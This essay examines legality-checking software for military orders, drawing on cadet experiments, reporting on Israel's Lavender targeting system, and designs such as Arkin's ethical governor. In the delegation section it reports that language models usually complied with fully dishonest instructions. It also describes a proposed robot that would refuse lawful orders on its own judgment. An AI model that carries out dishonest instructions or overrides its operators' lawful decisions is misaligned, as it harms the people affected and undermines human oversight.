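### Moral advice after three months together

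A short survey cannot show how people treat an adviser they have worked with for months. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets over a three-month course. Each cadet worked with an assistant on simulated command tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

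At the end, the cadets chose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from letting about 6 million soldiers die to save all the civilians, to letting about 4 million civilians die to save all the soldiers. Each cadet first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet chose a third time.

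After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their choice (49%), as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended with their original choice. By the end, about a third of all the cadets had become more protective of civilians, and one had become less so.

Many cadets seem to have distrusted the robot's morals. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets who changed their minds usually gave moral reasons, such as saving more lives, and seldom said they were just following the robot. If officers defer to a legality check in the same way, they may believe they judged the order for themselves.

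The experiment had no group that answered the same question three times without advice. The 48% of cadets who changed their choice may therefore include some who would have done so anyway, either because they thought again or because being asked again suggested that they should. The advice probably did have an effect, because choices moved towards saving the most lives after the first recommendation and towards protecting civilians after the second. The groups were also small, so the results are compatible with a true difference of about 25 percentage points between robot and human advisers, in either direction.

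No one asked the cadets what was lawful, either. They chose between two terrible outcomes, and a cadet could reasonably give more weight to one moral consideration after hearing an argument for it. A legal prohibition on deliberately killing civilians still applies even if killing them would reduce the total number of deaths. Some cadets applied such a rule and refused to change their choice. The experiment shows that advice can influence moral judgment, but it does not show that an officer would abandon a clear legal rule because a machine raised no objection.

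*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Belgium's Royal Military Academy that compared decisions made with and without AI. Thirty-six cadets and officers acted as drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI's advice, but the only effect they reported on attack decisions was that of scenario type. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the morally difficult ones, and 2% of those where they should have held fire.

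The 2% figure is reassuring about clear cases, but the group was small and the paper does not give separate results for when the AI was wrong. Participants reported feeling less responsible when they had AI advice, so the advice may change how responsible people feel even when it does not change their decisions.

### Reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

Evidence from actual combat is harder to interpret. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Sources also said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the machine's decisions.

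Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants, according to Fortune (2024). At one point its list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people, and sources said Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the computer's data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can have the final say and use it carelessly. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds them at least partly compatible, and asks what analysis and vetting followed once the machine produced a name.

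Kahn and colleagues go further, saying in a footnote that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, and attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. By contrast, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* that human approval of AI-generated targets has been largely nominal in both Gaza and Iran. They rely mostly on earlier reporting and analysis, so their paper doesn't independently confirm the 20-second figure. Outsiders cannot settle the question without records of how long reviewers spent on each target and what other vetting took place.

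Even if the figure is accurate, it does not establish automation bias. Abraham reported that the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. An officer who skips a review that nobody requires may be following policy rather than overestimating the machine. *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, treats organisational processes as a source of automation bias, along with users and technical design. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decision-makers.

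The number of targets also limits how carefully anyone can review them. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* says that the targeting systems generated more targets in a day than people could produce in a year, which created a need for rapid approval. One person reviewing 37,000 names would need about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer review would require far more reviewers or far fewer targets.

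Lavender also differed from a legality check in that it proposed people to attack, whereas a legality check would warn against attacking some of them. But a force could add a legality check to the same process, and then treat the absence of a warning as a reason to shorten the human review further. In twenty seconds, an officer might be able to see whether the check had raised a warning, but could not find out why the person was on the list or who else was in the building.

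### Deferring to a machine and deferring to a lawyer

A supporter of legality checks might argue that relying on software is no worse than relying on legal advisers, as officers already do. Experiments with cadets offer some support. West Point cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice as after human advice (6.5% and 6.1% of rounds), and Tossell and colleagues found little difference between robot and human assistants. In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey, the most persuasive adviser was a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, people were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

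None of the human advisers in these studies was a lawyer. An officer has better reasons to defer to a trained legal adviser than to an anonymous analyst, and doing so is often the responsible choice. It could also be reasonable to defer to a legality check that had proved more accurate than the officer on similar orders. Measuring how much officers defer is therefore not enough to show that they are making a mistake.

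A lawyer and a software check differ mainly in how they handle an order that leaves something out, such as the survivors on a damaged boat. A lawyer can ask whether anyone is still aboard, refuse to clear the strike until someone finds out, and explain the concern to the commander. A developer could build software that asks such questions, but if a check only raises flags, the officer may not be able to tell whether a clean result accounted for possible survivors.

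Lawyers also miss things, but not all the same things. If one brigade's lawyer misunderstands a rule, a lawyer at a higher headquarters may catch the mistake. If both headquarters use the same software, it could fail to flag the same unlawful order at both, and the officers at the second might take its result as confirmation of the first.

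## Finding out whether officers feel less responsible

An officer can read every order carefully and still feel less responsible for the decision because software has also checked the order. This does not change the officer's legal liability, but it could affect whether the officer questions the order, calls a lawyer or refuses. Nobody appears to have measured this feeling in officers using a legality check. The nearest evidence comes from older research on people in groups and newer experiments on soldiers and on people working with AI.

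### When someone else could act

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in New York, and the New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. Later research found that far fewer had seen the attack and that at least one neighbour went to help her. But the story led the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to test how people behave when others could also help.

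In Darley and Latané's 1968 experiment, students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and then heard what sounded like one of the others having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed the result to diffusion of responsibility. Indifference doesn't explain it, because many who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset.

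Having more listeners did not necessarily leave the person in trouble worse off. If five real listeners had each independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help would have been 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. A 2011 review by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,700 people, found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. A 2020 study by Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and help was more likely when more people were present.

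That reassurance doesn't apply well to a legality check. Any of the five listeners could have gone for help, so one could make up for another's inaction. But a check can only flag the kinds of unlawful order it can detect, and if an officer feels less of a duty to question the other kinds, nobody makes up for it.

Another experiment by Latané and Darley is closer to the case where the software flags nothing. Smoke came into a room through a vent while people filled in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. The people sitting with the actors seem to have taken their calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. An officer could draw the same conclusion from the lack of a flag and still feel fully responsible for the decision, so a force that asks officers only how responsible they feel would miss this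 effect.

Bystanders may hold back because they fear looking foolish in front of others. An officer has little reason to fear this with software, but might still worry about looking foolish to a commander who knows that the check found nothing.

### How people excuse themselves

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied people who cause harm rather than people who fail to prevent it. He argued that people usually hold back from wrongdoing because they expect to condemn themselves for it, and he called the ways they avoid this self-condemnation "moral disengagement". They may tell themselves that the act serves a good cause, describe it in milder language, compare it with something worse, or play down its effects. They may also dehumanise or blame the victims. Or they may put the responsibility on an authority, or spread it across a group in which everyone does a small part.

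A legality check could make officers feel less responsible in several ways. An officer might say that an order "cleared" when the software merely didn't flag it, or think a doubtful attack is justified because it passed a legal review. Officers can easily spread responsibility when one person writes the order, software checks it and another person approves it. It is harder to shift responsibility to an authority, since the software has no power to command anyone, but an officer may reason that the force would not have fielded the check unless it wanted officers to rely on it.

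People can dehumanise or blame their victims without any software. A check might even make this harder if it reminds officers that civilians are at the target. Bandura's theory therefore identifies ways a check could weaken officers' sense of responsibility, but it doesn't show that this will happen.

### Measuring the feeling

The simplest method is to ask officers how responsible they feel, but they may give the answer that makes them look good. They learn that commanders remain responsible for their decisions, so they know what they are supposed to say.

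Researchers therefore also measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. They use the fact that when people press a key deliberately and then hear a tone, they judge the time between the two to be shorter than when a similar movement was involuntary. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) describes this effect as a possible measure of the sense of agency. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency. In the study's flight simulator, estimates grew longer as automation did more of the flying.

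The interval measure is harder to fake than a rating, but what it means for conduct is less clear. Someone can feel that they caused a tone without feeling morally responsible for a death. The two measures often disagree, as in the military experiments below.

### Orders, rank and training

Most officers reading a clean result will also have an order from a superior, and orders alone can weaken the sense of agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) tested this in Belgium with real electric shocks. One participant sat facing another and could press a key to give them a painful shock and earn a little money, or a different key to give no shock. In one condition the participant chose freely, and in the other an experimenter told them which key to press. A tone followed each key press, and the participant who had pressed the key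 estimated the delay. The pair later swapped roles, so everyone knew what the shocks felt like.

The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone. They treated a weaker response as a sign that the person was processing the outcome of the action less fully.

The first study compared 39 civilian students with 38 cadets who had just begun officer training. The second compared 28 new cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets, who had about five years of training and the rank of lieutenant.

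| Group | Sense of agency under orders, compared with free choice | Brain response to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Weaker | Weaker under orders |
| New cadets | No clear difference | Weaker under orders |
| Privates | No clear difference | Low in both conditions |
| Senior cadets | Weaker | High in both conditions |

Orders made no clear difference to the sense of agency of privates and new cadets. Caspar and colleagues think that these groups had a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely, because life in a hierarchy had made choosing feel like obeying. On this view, officer training restores the normal difference between the two, perhaps because it stresses accountability.

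This interpretation is plausible but uncertain. The researchers rescaled each person's estimates around that person's own average, so the scores show the gap between free and ordered actions better than they show differences in overall levels between groups. They also tested different people at each stage of training instead of following the same people through it. An alternative explanation is that cadets with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay in the army, but the researchers found that new cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left, which counts against it.

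The results for senior cadets are the most relevant to a legality check. Training did not protect their sense of agency when they were under orders, although their brain response to the outcome stayed strong. In the first study, it also made no difference whether a uniformed officer or a civilian scientist gave the orders. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) similarly found that the effect of orders did not depend on the status of the person giving them. An instruction may therefore weaken the sense of agency even when it doesn't come from someone of high rank. These findings don't show whether an instruction from a machine would do the same, and a clean result from a legality check is not an instruction.

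A force would most like to know whether people with a stronger sense of agency are more likely to refuse an unlawful order. The researchers could not test this in the 2020 experiments because almost nobody disobeyed.

### Cadets advised by an AI

A team that included Caspar and Lo Bue later studied AI advice at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports their pilot, in which 31 cadets acted as drone operators. A simple radar display showed groups of allies and sometimes an enemy. If the cadets left an enemy alone, five allies would die. In the difficult trials, attacking the enemy risked killing between 10 and 30 nearby allies.

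Each cadet did the task with three levels of support and then rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. With only a basic visual aid, the average rating was 84. It fell to 72 when the system displayed the risk to allies, and to 59 when it recommended whether to attack. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Neither the interval measure nor the share of trials in which cadets attacked changed significantly with the level of support.

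The drop from 84 to 72 is especially relevant because the system gave no advice at that level. It only calculated a risk that the cadets could have worked out themselves. If that is enough to make people feel less responsible, a legality check might do the same even if it recommends nothing.

The follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), varied the AI's behavior. Cadets again acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They did one block of trials without an AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Each block mixed morally difficult trials with two kinds of easy trial.

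The AI's input influenced what cadets decided in the morally difficult trials. Cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either the conservative or the aggressive AI than with none. A legality check is closer to the conservative AI, since its job is to warn against attacks. It could therefore lead to better decisions and still leave officers feeling less responsible for them.

The interval measure gave a different result, indicating a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials. The pilot study had produced the opposite result, but a flaw in its software may have spread the delays unevenly between types of trial. In both experiments, the drop when cadets had more help appeared in their ratings, so the evidence concerns the responsibility they reported more than their basic feeling of having acted.

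Salatino and colleagues found a smaller drop in their experiment on time pressure. Participants rated their responsibility at an average of 75 without AI advice and 69 with it, again on a scale from −100 to 100. Ratings were also slightly lower when participants had less time to decide (71 compared with 73). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and participants still described themselves as largely responsible.

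In another experiment, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect. Overall, participants felt less responsible with the AI, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when its recommendations were wrong.

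That adjustment probably depends on noticing the error. An officer who sees a ridiculous recommendation knows the decision is theirs to correct. But when a legality check misses an unlawful order, the officer sees no flag, just as with a lawful order, so nothing prompts them to take the responsibility back.

### Handing the act to an AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that people can show less moral restraint when they use AI to act for them. It reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others instructed a machine that reported for them.

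| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The results were similar whether participants had to use the machine or could choose to. The vaguer the instruction, the more people cheated, probably because they never had to state the lie explicitly. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Zoe Rahwan calls the machine a kind of "buffer" and compares using it to sending a drone into a shop to take something.

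The buffer is inferred from behaviour, though. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. People may have cheated because they felt less responsible, because they thought they could deny it, or because they took a dial marked "maximize profit" as an invitation to cheat. Follow-up work that Köbis describes in the same interview somewhat supports the last explanation, because people misused a setting less when it was labelled "maximize cheating".

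When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, there was no clear evidence in the die-roll task that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a tax task, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%, a small difference. The agents differed more in whether they complied. Human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models usually complied. Those models are now old, but the result shows that an organisation can lose a check on dishonest instructions when it replaces a person who might refuse them.

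Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that delegating to a machine might make wrongdoing easier because the person is further from the victim, may not understand how the machine gets its results, and has something else to blame. They add that people can also delegate good acts, such as regular donations. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. So delegation doesn't always make people behave worse, and its effect depends on the task and the form of the instruction.

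A smaller role for the AI may also change behaviour. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did so, even though it made the experiment take much longer, and they gave significantly less money than those who did not. Participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

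Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest. But generous people were more likely to involve it, which by itself should have raised the amounts given. Tontrup and Sprigman suggest that these people had more guilt to avoid. If they are right, an AI check could appeal most to conscientious officers who are uneasy about an order and don't want to feel solely responsible for it.

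### Being checked by an AI

In the delegation experiments, a person gives an instruction and a machine carries it out. With a legality check, the machine only assesses the order, so it does not come between the officer and the act. The officer still gives the order or approves the attack, knowing what it is meant to do.

*Who is controlling whom?* argues that this arrangement has a moral advantage. A person who supervises an AI that acts may become a "moral scapegoat" for its mistakes, whereas an act remains more closely tied to the person when the person acts and the AI supervises. But officers may not feel responsible even if they are. The Belgian cadets also made every decision themselves and still reported feeling less responsible when an AI helped.

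A machine may also deter dishonesty less than a human reviewer does. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Alain Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Dishonest people also preferred to deal with the machine. An officer might likewise find it easier to omit an awkward fact from a form than from a conversation with a military lawyer. If so, replacing the lawyer with software would remove a restraint, but adding software alongside the lawyer would not.

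Other experiments suggest that people can largely ignore AI help. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a person producing an object, and asked them to decide whether to shoot or hold fire. The screen showed a correct AI label, an incorrect one or none. The label made no significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly, even in blurred footage. Whatever the label, most cadets were confident that they had decided correctly, including when they were wrong.

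The researchers asked about confidence rather than responsibility, and their experiment was small enough that they could have missed a modest effect. The cadets could also see the object. An officer seldom has such direct evidence about an order's legality, so may have more reason to rely on the AI's check.

### Feeling more responsible beside an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the Belgian results. Participants imagined working at a bank in a team of two, with either an AI or a human as their partner. They then learned that their team had caused harm, such as by discriminating against loan applicants, but not which member was at fault. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants took more responsibility when their partner was an AI.

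The difference was 7 points in one experiment (48 compared with 41) and about 10 points in two others. Earlier research had suggested that people would blame the machine when they could, but the researchers predicted the opposite, and the results supported their prediction. A further experiment, in which participants judged someone else's team, suggested that people put more of the responsibility on the human because they thought the AI had less freedom to choose.

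The scenarios were imaginary, which makes it easier to accept blame. Participants also gave their ratings after learning of the harm, whereas an officer's care depends on how responsible they feel before approving the order. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, although they found the same pattern in all four experiments.

Still, these results need not conflict with the Belgian ones, because the two studies made different comparisons. The Belgian team compared working with an AI to working without one, and found that people felt less responsible with the AI. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner to a human partner, and found that people felt more responsible with the AI. Both findings would be true if people feel most responsible alone, somewhat less with an AI, and less still with another person. None of these experiments tested all three arrangements on the same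 task, so this ordering is a guess.

If it is right, the effect of a legality check depends on what it replaces. An officer who used to decide alone may feel slightly less responsible with the check, while one who used to rely on a lawyer may feel more responsible when software replaces the lawyer. That wouldn't make the software a better choice, since the officer may have felt less responsible before because the lawyer did part of the work.

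### What this means for a clean result

The Belgian experiments are the best guide, because they involved future officers, decisions to use force and a person who remained in charge. They suggest that officers with a legality check would report feeling somewhat less responsible than officers with no review. The size of the drop is hard to predict, because it was 6 points on a 200-point scale in one experiment and 25 in another, and both were simulations in which nobody could die.

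A clean result could have a weaker effect than the advice those cadets received. Software that raises no flag has not recommended the attack, so the officer has less reason to hold it responsible. But officers would see clean results day after day, usually alongside an order from a superior, and either the repetition or the order could make the effect stronger. The experiments were too short to show what happens after months of use, and none combined a superior's order with an AI's assessment.

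The delegation experiments apply less well to officers who read a clean result and then decide. The 15% honesty rate came from people who could profit by giving a machine a vague instruction and letting it cheat for them, and it would be wrong to expect anything similar from these officers. The experiments apply more directly to a commander who tells a targeting system to find as many targets as possible and leaves it to work out how. Adding a legality check to that system would not remove the problem, and it might make the commander feel even less responsible for the outcome.

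It is also unclear how much a small drop in felt responsibility matters. In the pilot, responsibility ratings fell sharply as support increased, but the share of attacks did not change significantly. Officers who feel a little less responsible may do their job just as well. An officer might also feel fully responsible and still miss an unlawful order because the check didn't flag it, for the reasons the automation-bias experiments suggest.

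A force could test whether officers feel less responsible by asking them, during an exercise, to rate their responsibility straight after each decision, before they learn the outcome. It would need to assign them at random to work alone, with the AI check, or with a lawyer, because the check could look harmful or beneficial depending on which alternative it was compared with. The ratings should be confidential, since few officers will tell their commander that they felt less responsible for an attack. The force should also record what the officers did, such as how often they asked who was at the target or sent an order back with a question. If officers keep asking those questions, the check has probably done little damage even if the ratings fall, but high ratings shouldn't reassure the force if officers stop asking.

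## Choosing whether the check advises, warns or blocks

A force that fields a legality check has to decide what the software does when it finds a problem. The software can give advice when an officer asks, show an unprompted warning, or stop the attack. This choice changes how much the officer has to decide, which affects how carefully they read the next order and how much practice they get at judging orders.

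### A drone over My Lai

*Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) sorts military AI into tools, coaches and enforcers. A tool has a narrow job and little discretion. A coach can weigh goals against each other and recommend a course of action, but people can ignore it. If people can't ignore it, it is an enforcer. For example, an alarm clock that rings is a tool, but one that recommended finding a job with a later start would be a coach.

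In their My Lai example, the drone takes the place of the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson. Thompson landed during the massacre and told Lieutenant Calley that the people there appeared to be civilians and that nobody had fired on the Americans. Calley told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get people out of a bunker himself, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on him or the civilians. What a drone could do in his place depends on its setting:

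| Setting | What the drone does | What the officer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Sends video of the village | Whether the people are civilians and whether the attack is lawful |
| Coach | Reports that the people appear to be civilians and recommends a ceasefire | Whether to accept the recommendation |
| Coach that reports | Also tells a higher headquarters if the officer ignores it | Whether to accept, knowing that someone may ask why not |
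| Enforcer | Threatens to shoot unless the soldiers stop | Almost nothing about this attack |

Calley in effect already had a coach, because Thompson told him the relevant facts in person. Advice helps an officer who lacks a fact or hasn't thought about it, and neither was true of Calley. Probasco and Jang accept that coaching might not prevent another My Lai, because a commander could ignore the drone or shoot it down. A message to every soldier in the village might have done more good than a message to Calley. Reporting to headquarters would have made it riskier for him to ignore the drone, but reporting works only if the officers there want to know, and the Army tried to cover up the massacre.

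Blocking is also limited in practice, because software can prevent a missile launch or refuse to pass on a strike order, but it can't stop a soldier from firing a rifle.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. Before a robot fires, this software compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, and a list of obligations, drawn from the mission's rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions and at least one obligation requires it. The software then looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least collateral damage.

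*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of a companion program for the people in charge, called the responsibility adviser. Before a mission, the operator logs in and enters the date of their last training. They read each obligation in plain language, click to accept it, and see related cases from the news with the law that applied. They also read any prohibitions that have changed since their training. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

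If the governor forbids an attack, the operator can ask to override the decision. The adviser lists each rule the attack would break, explains why, and shows any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator has to tick off every violation. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must authorise the override, and the system notifies higher authorities and legal counsel at once. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the operator, who accepts all responsibility for what it does. The operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading anything.

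This is a good answer to blame-shifting, at least for overrides, because someone who has ticked off a list of violations can hardly say later that the machine misled them. Arkin and colleagues still advise against overrides in general, and suggest it may be wise to leave the option out so that the system can only err on the side of not firing.

Giving the second key to the operator's immediate superior would weaken a legality check, because unlawful orders usually come from superiors. If that superior gave the order, the person whose order is in doubt would hold the second key. For Calley, that person would have been his captain. A legal adviser or an officer from another headquarters would be a better choice.

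The design also requires a lot of reading, much of it the same from one mission to the next, and an operator who clicks through the same screens every day may stop reading them. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss whether operators would lose the ability to judge for themselves, and their feasibility test did not address this. An experimenter played a naive user, and the test showed only that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen.

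### A weapon that only aborts

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think the ethical governor covers too much. It has to reason about everything the law permits, including whether an attack is proportionate, and they argue that more complex reasoning creates more chances of a fatal error. They call this approach "maximally-just" AI and propose "minimally-just" AI instead, which covers only a short list of things a weapon must not hit. People choose the target as they do now. The weapon aborts if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender, and keeps a log for later review.

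One hope for AI is that it could prevent incidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. The attack may have been lawful when the officer ordered it, and the officer may have no time to reconsider once the bomb is falling. If the AI aborts the strike then, it takes no decision away from the officer and presumably does what they would have wanted.

However, the weapon responds only to unexpected symbols. Galliott and Scholz let people decide how to treat symbols that the targeting staff already know about, because an enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store to protect it. The design guards against mistakes much better than against crimes, because an officer who knowingly ordered an attack on a real hospital could presumably get it through by recording the red cross as expected.

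Galliott and Scholz warn that relying on complex, hard-to-explain systems may weaken operators' own moral decision-making, so that nobody can easily take over when the system fails. They direct this warning at more ambitious systems than their own, which is mostly fair because theirs leaves nearly every judgment to people. But if the bomb has a red-cross detector, an officer might still make less effort to find out whether there is a hospital near the target.

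Grimal and Pollard would give the machine a much larger role. Their robot would refuse even a lawful order if it detected that the person giving it was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects the pilot's error, though they acknowledge that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet. The comparison overstates what the robot could detect, because instruments can measure the conditions that cause a stall but not a desire for revenge.

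### Whether a blocked officer is obeying the law

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel objects to blocking even when it works. He argues that complying with the law means deliberately following it when you could have broken it. If an officer commands an unlawful attack and the weapon refuses, nothing connects the officer's intention to the lawful result. The officer is doing "some third thing", neither following the law nor breaking it. He thinks the problem gets worse as refusal systems become more explicitly tied to the law, because they leave people less able to comply for themselves.

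He is right that an officer who tries to order an unlawful attack and is blocked hasn't respected the law. But that isn't a reason to remove the block. Someone who tries to open a locked medicine cabinet and gives up hasn't respected the rules on controlled drugs either, yet few people would conclude that the hospital should remove the lock.

The lock also makes no difference to a nurse who never wanted to steal anything. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this point more generally by imagining a person who decides to do something for their own reasons, unaware that someone else would have made them do it if they had decided otherwise. Frankfurt argued that this person is just as responsible as if nobody had been waiting, because the other person never had to step in. Similarly, an officer who rejects a target because attacking it would be unlawful has followed the law, even if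 the weapon would have blocked the attack anyway.

Two-person rules raise the same issue. If one officer wants to carry out an unlawful attack and the second refuses to turn the key, the first hasn't complied with the law either. People don't usually see this as a reason to abolish two-person rules. Two-person rules do have one advantage over a software block, because a human being has judged the order and can answer for that judgment.

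Two survivors clinging to wreckage want to live, and it matters little to them whether an officer spared them or a system blocked the launch. Holland Michel accepts that the practical consequences might be indistinguishable. It would be hard to explain to the survivors why the officer's freedom to comply should come before their lives. But this argument for blocking depends on the block being accurate, since wrongly stopping a lawful attack can kill the people the attack would have protected.

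*Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) raises the related worry that autonomous weapons could comply strictly with the law of armed conflict and still clash with its humanitarian ethos. Both arguments give reasons to want more than lawful results, but no good reason to accept unlawful ones.

Holland Michel's argument is stronger when applied to an officer who approves every target and leaves the weapon to determine which attacks are lawful. That officer has stopped trying to follow the law, but may have no unlawful strikes on record. A force that installs a block should therefore review the attacks the block stopped. A unit that has carried out no unlawful strikes still has a serious problem if the software has correctly blocked thirty.

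### Moral deskilling

Officers who seldom have to judge orders may eventually become worse at it, which is called moral deskilling. The idea of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman's 1974 study of factory work, which described how automation devalued the skills of machinists and other workers. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applied it to soldiers' moral skills.

Following Aristotle, Vallor holds that people acquire virtues through practice. People become honest by repeatedly telling the truth and gradually learning whom to tell, when and how. Soldiers likewise learn restraint by making decisions about force and getting feedback from people who already have the skill. Soldiers lose this practice if machines make those decisions.

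Vallor argues that keeping a human supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because people need experience making such decisions themselves before they can judge when to overrule one. She thinks reading about ethics is not enough, and she doubts that simulators can reproduce the moral gravity of real decisions.

Vallor was writing about autonomous weapons and cyber defences, which take over the decision. With a legality check, the officer still approves every order, so the check removes less practice, but it may change what officers practise. In the earlier illustration, about ten flags in eleven were false alarms. Officers who concentrated on flagged orders would get plenty of practice at dismissing warnings and very little at finding legal problems that nobody had pointed out.

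This argument is weaker if unlawful orders are rare, because most officers would then get little practice at recognising them even without a check. Hovd (2023) argues similarly in *Tools of war and virtue* that the average soldier sees too little combat to develop moral virtues from that experience alone, so military courage or restraint must build on the ordinary kind. Hovd also argues that if only war could teach people to judge conduct in war, civilians would have no basis for overseeing the armed forces.

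Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor also held up as a model. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia. He had been a Boy Scout and was active in the Episcopal church. Hovd thinks this upbringing helped prepare him for what he did at My Lai.

One biography can't settle the matter. The soldiers who carried out the massacre had also grown up outside the army. Nobody needs military experience to recognise a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to kill infants. Judging whether a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians is much harder, and Vallor's emphasis on practice is more convincing for that kind of judgment.

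Hovd still takes deskilling seriously, but thinks its most likely cause is a change in the institution rather than in the individual. American college basketball banned the dunk from 1967 to 1976, which made players who relied on it less effective even though they hadn't changed. New technology can affect officers in a similar way. Drones made air strikes cheaper and less risky for the side using them, so the United States could carry out more of them. The people supervising individual strikes may not have been able to see how the whole campaign affected the civilians living under it. Hovd therefore thinks military leaders may be more at risk of ethical deskilling than operators.

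A legality check that assesses each strike separately could have the same blind spot, because it would not show that the force is now carrying out five times as many strikes.

On the other hand, Hovd considers it "largely ethically unproblematic" for ethical knowledge to move from professionals into technology and institutional structures. The danger is that the institution loses the knowledge. An army still has it if its own lawyers write the check's rules and understand why it flags an order, but may not if it buys a contractor's product whose rules it cannot inspect.

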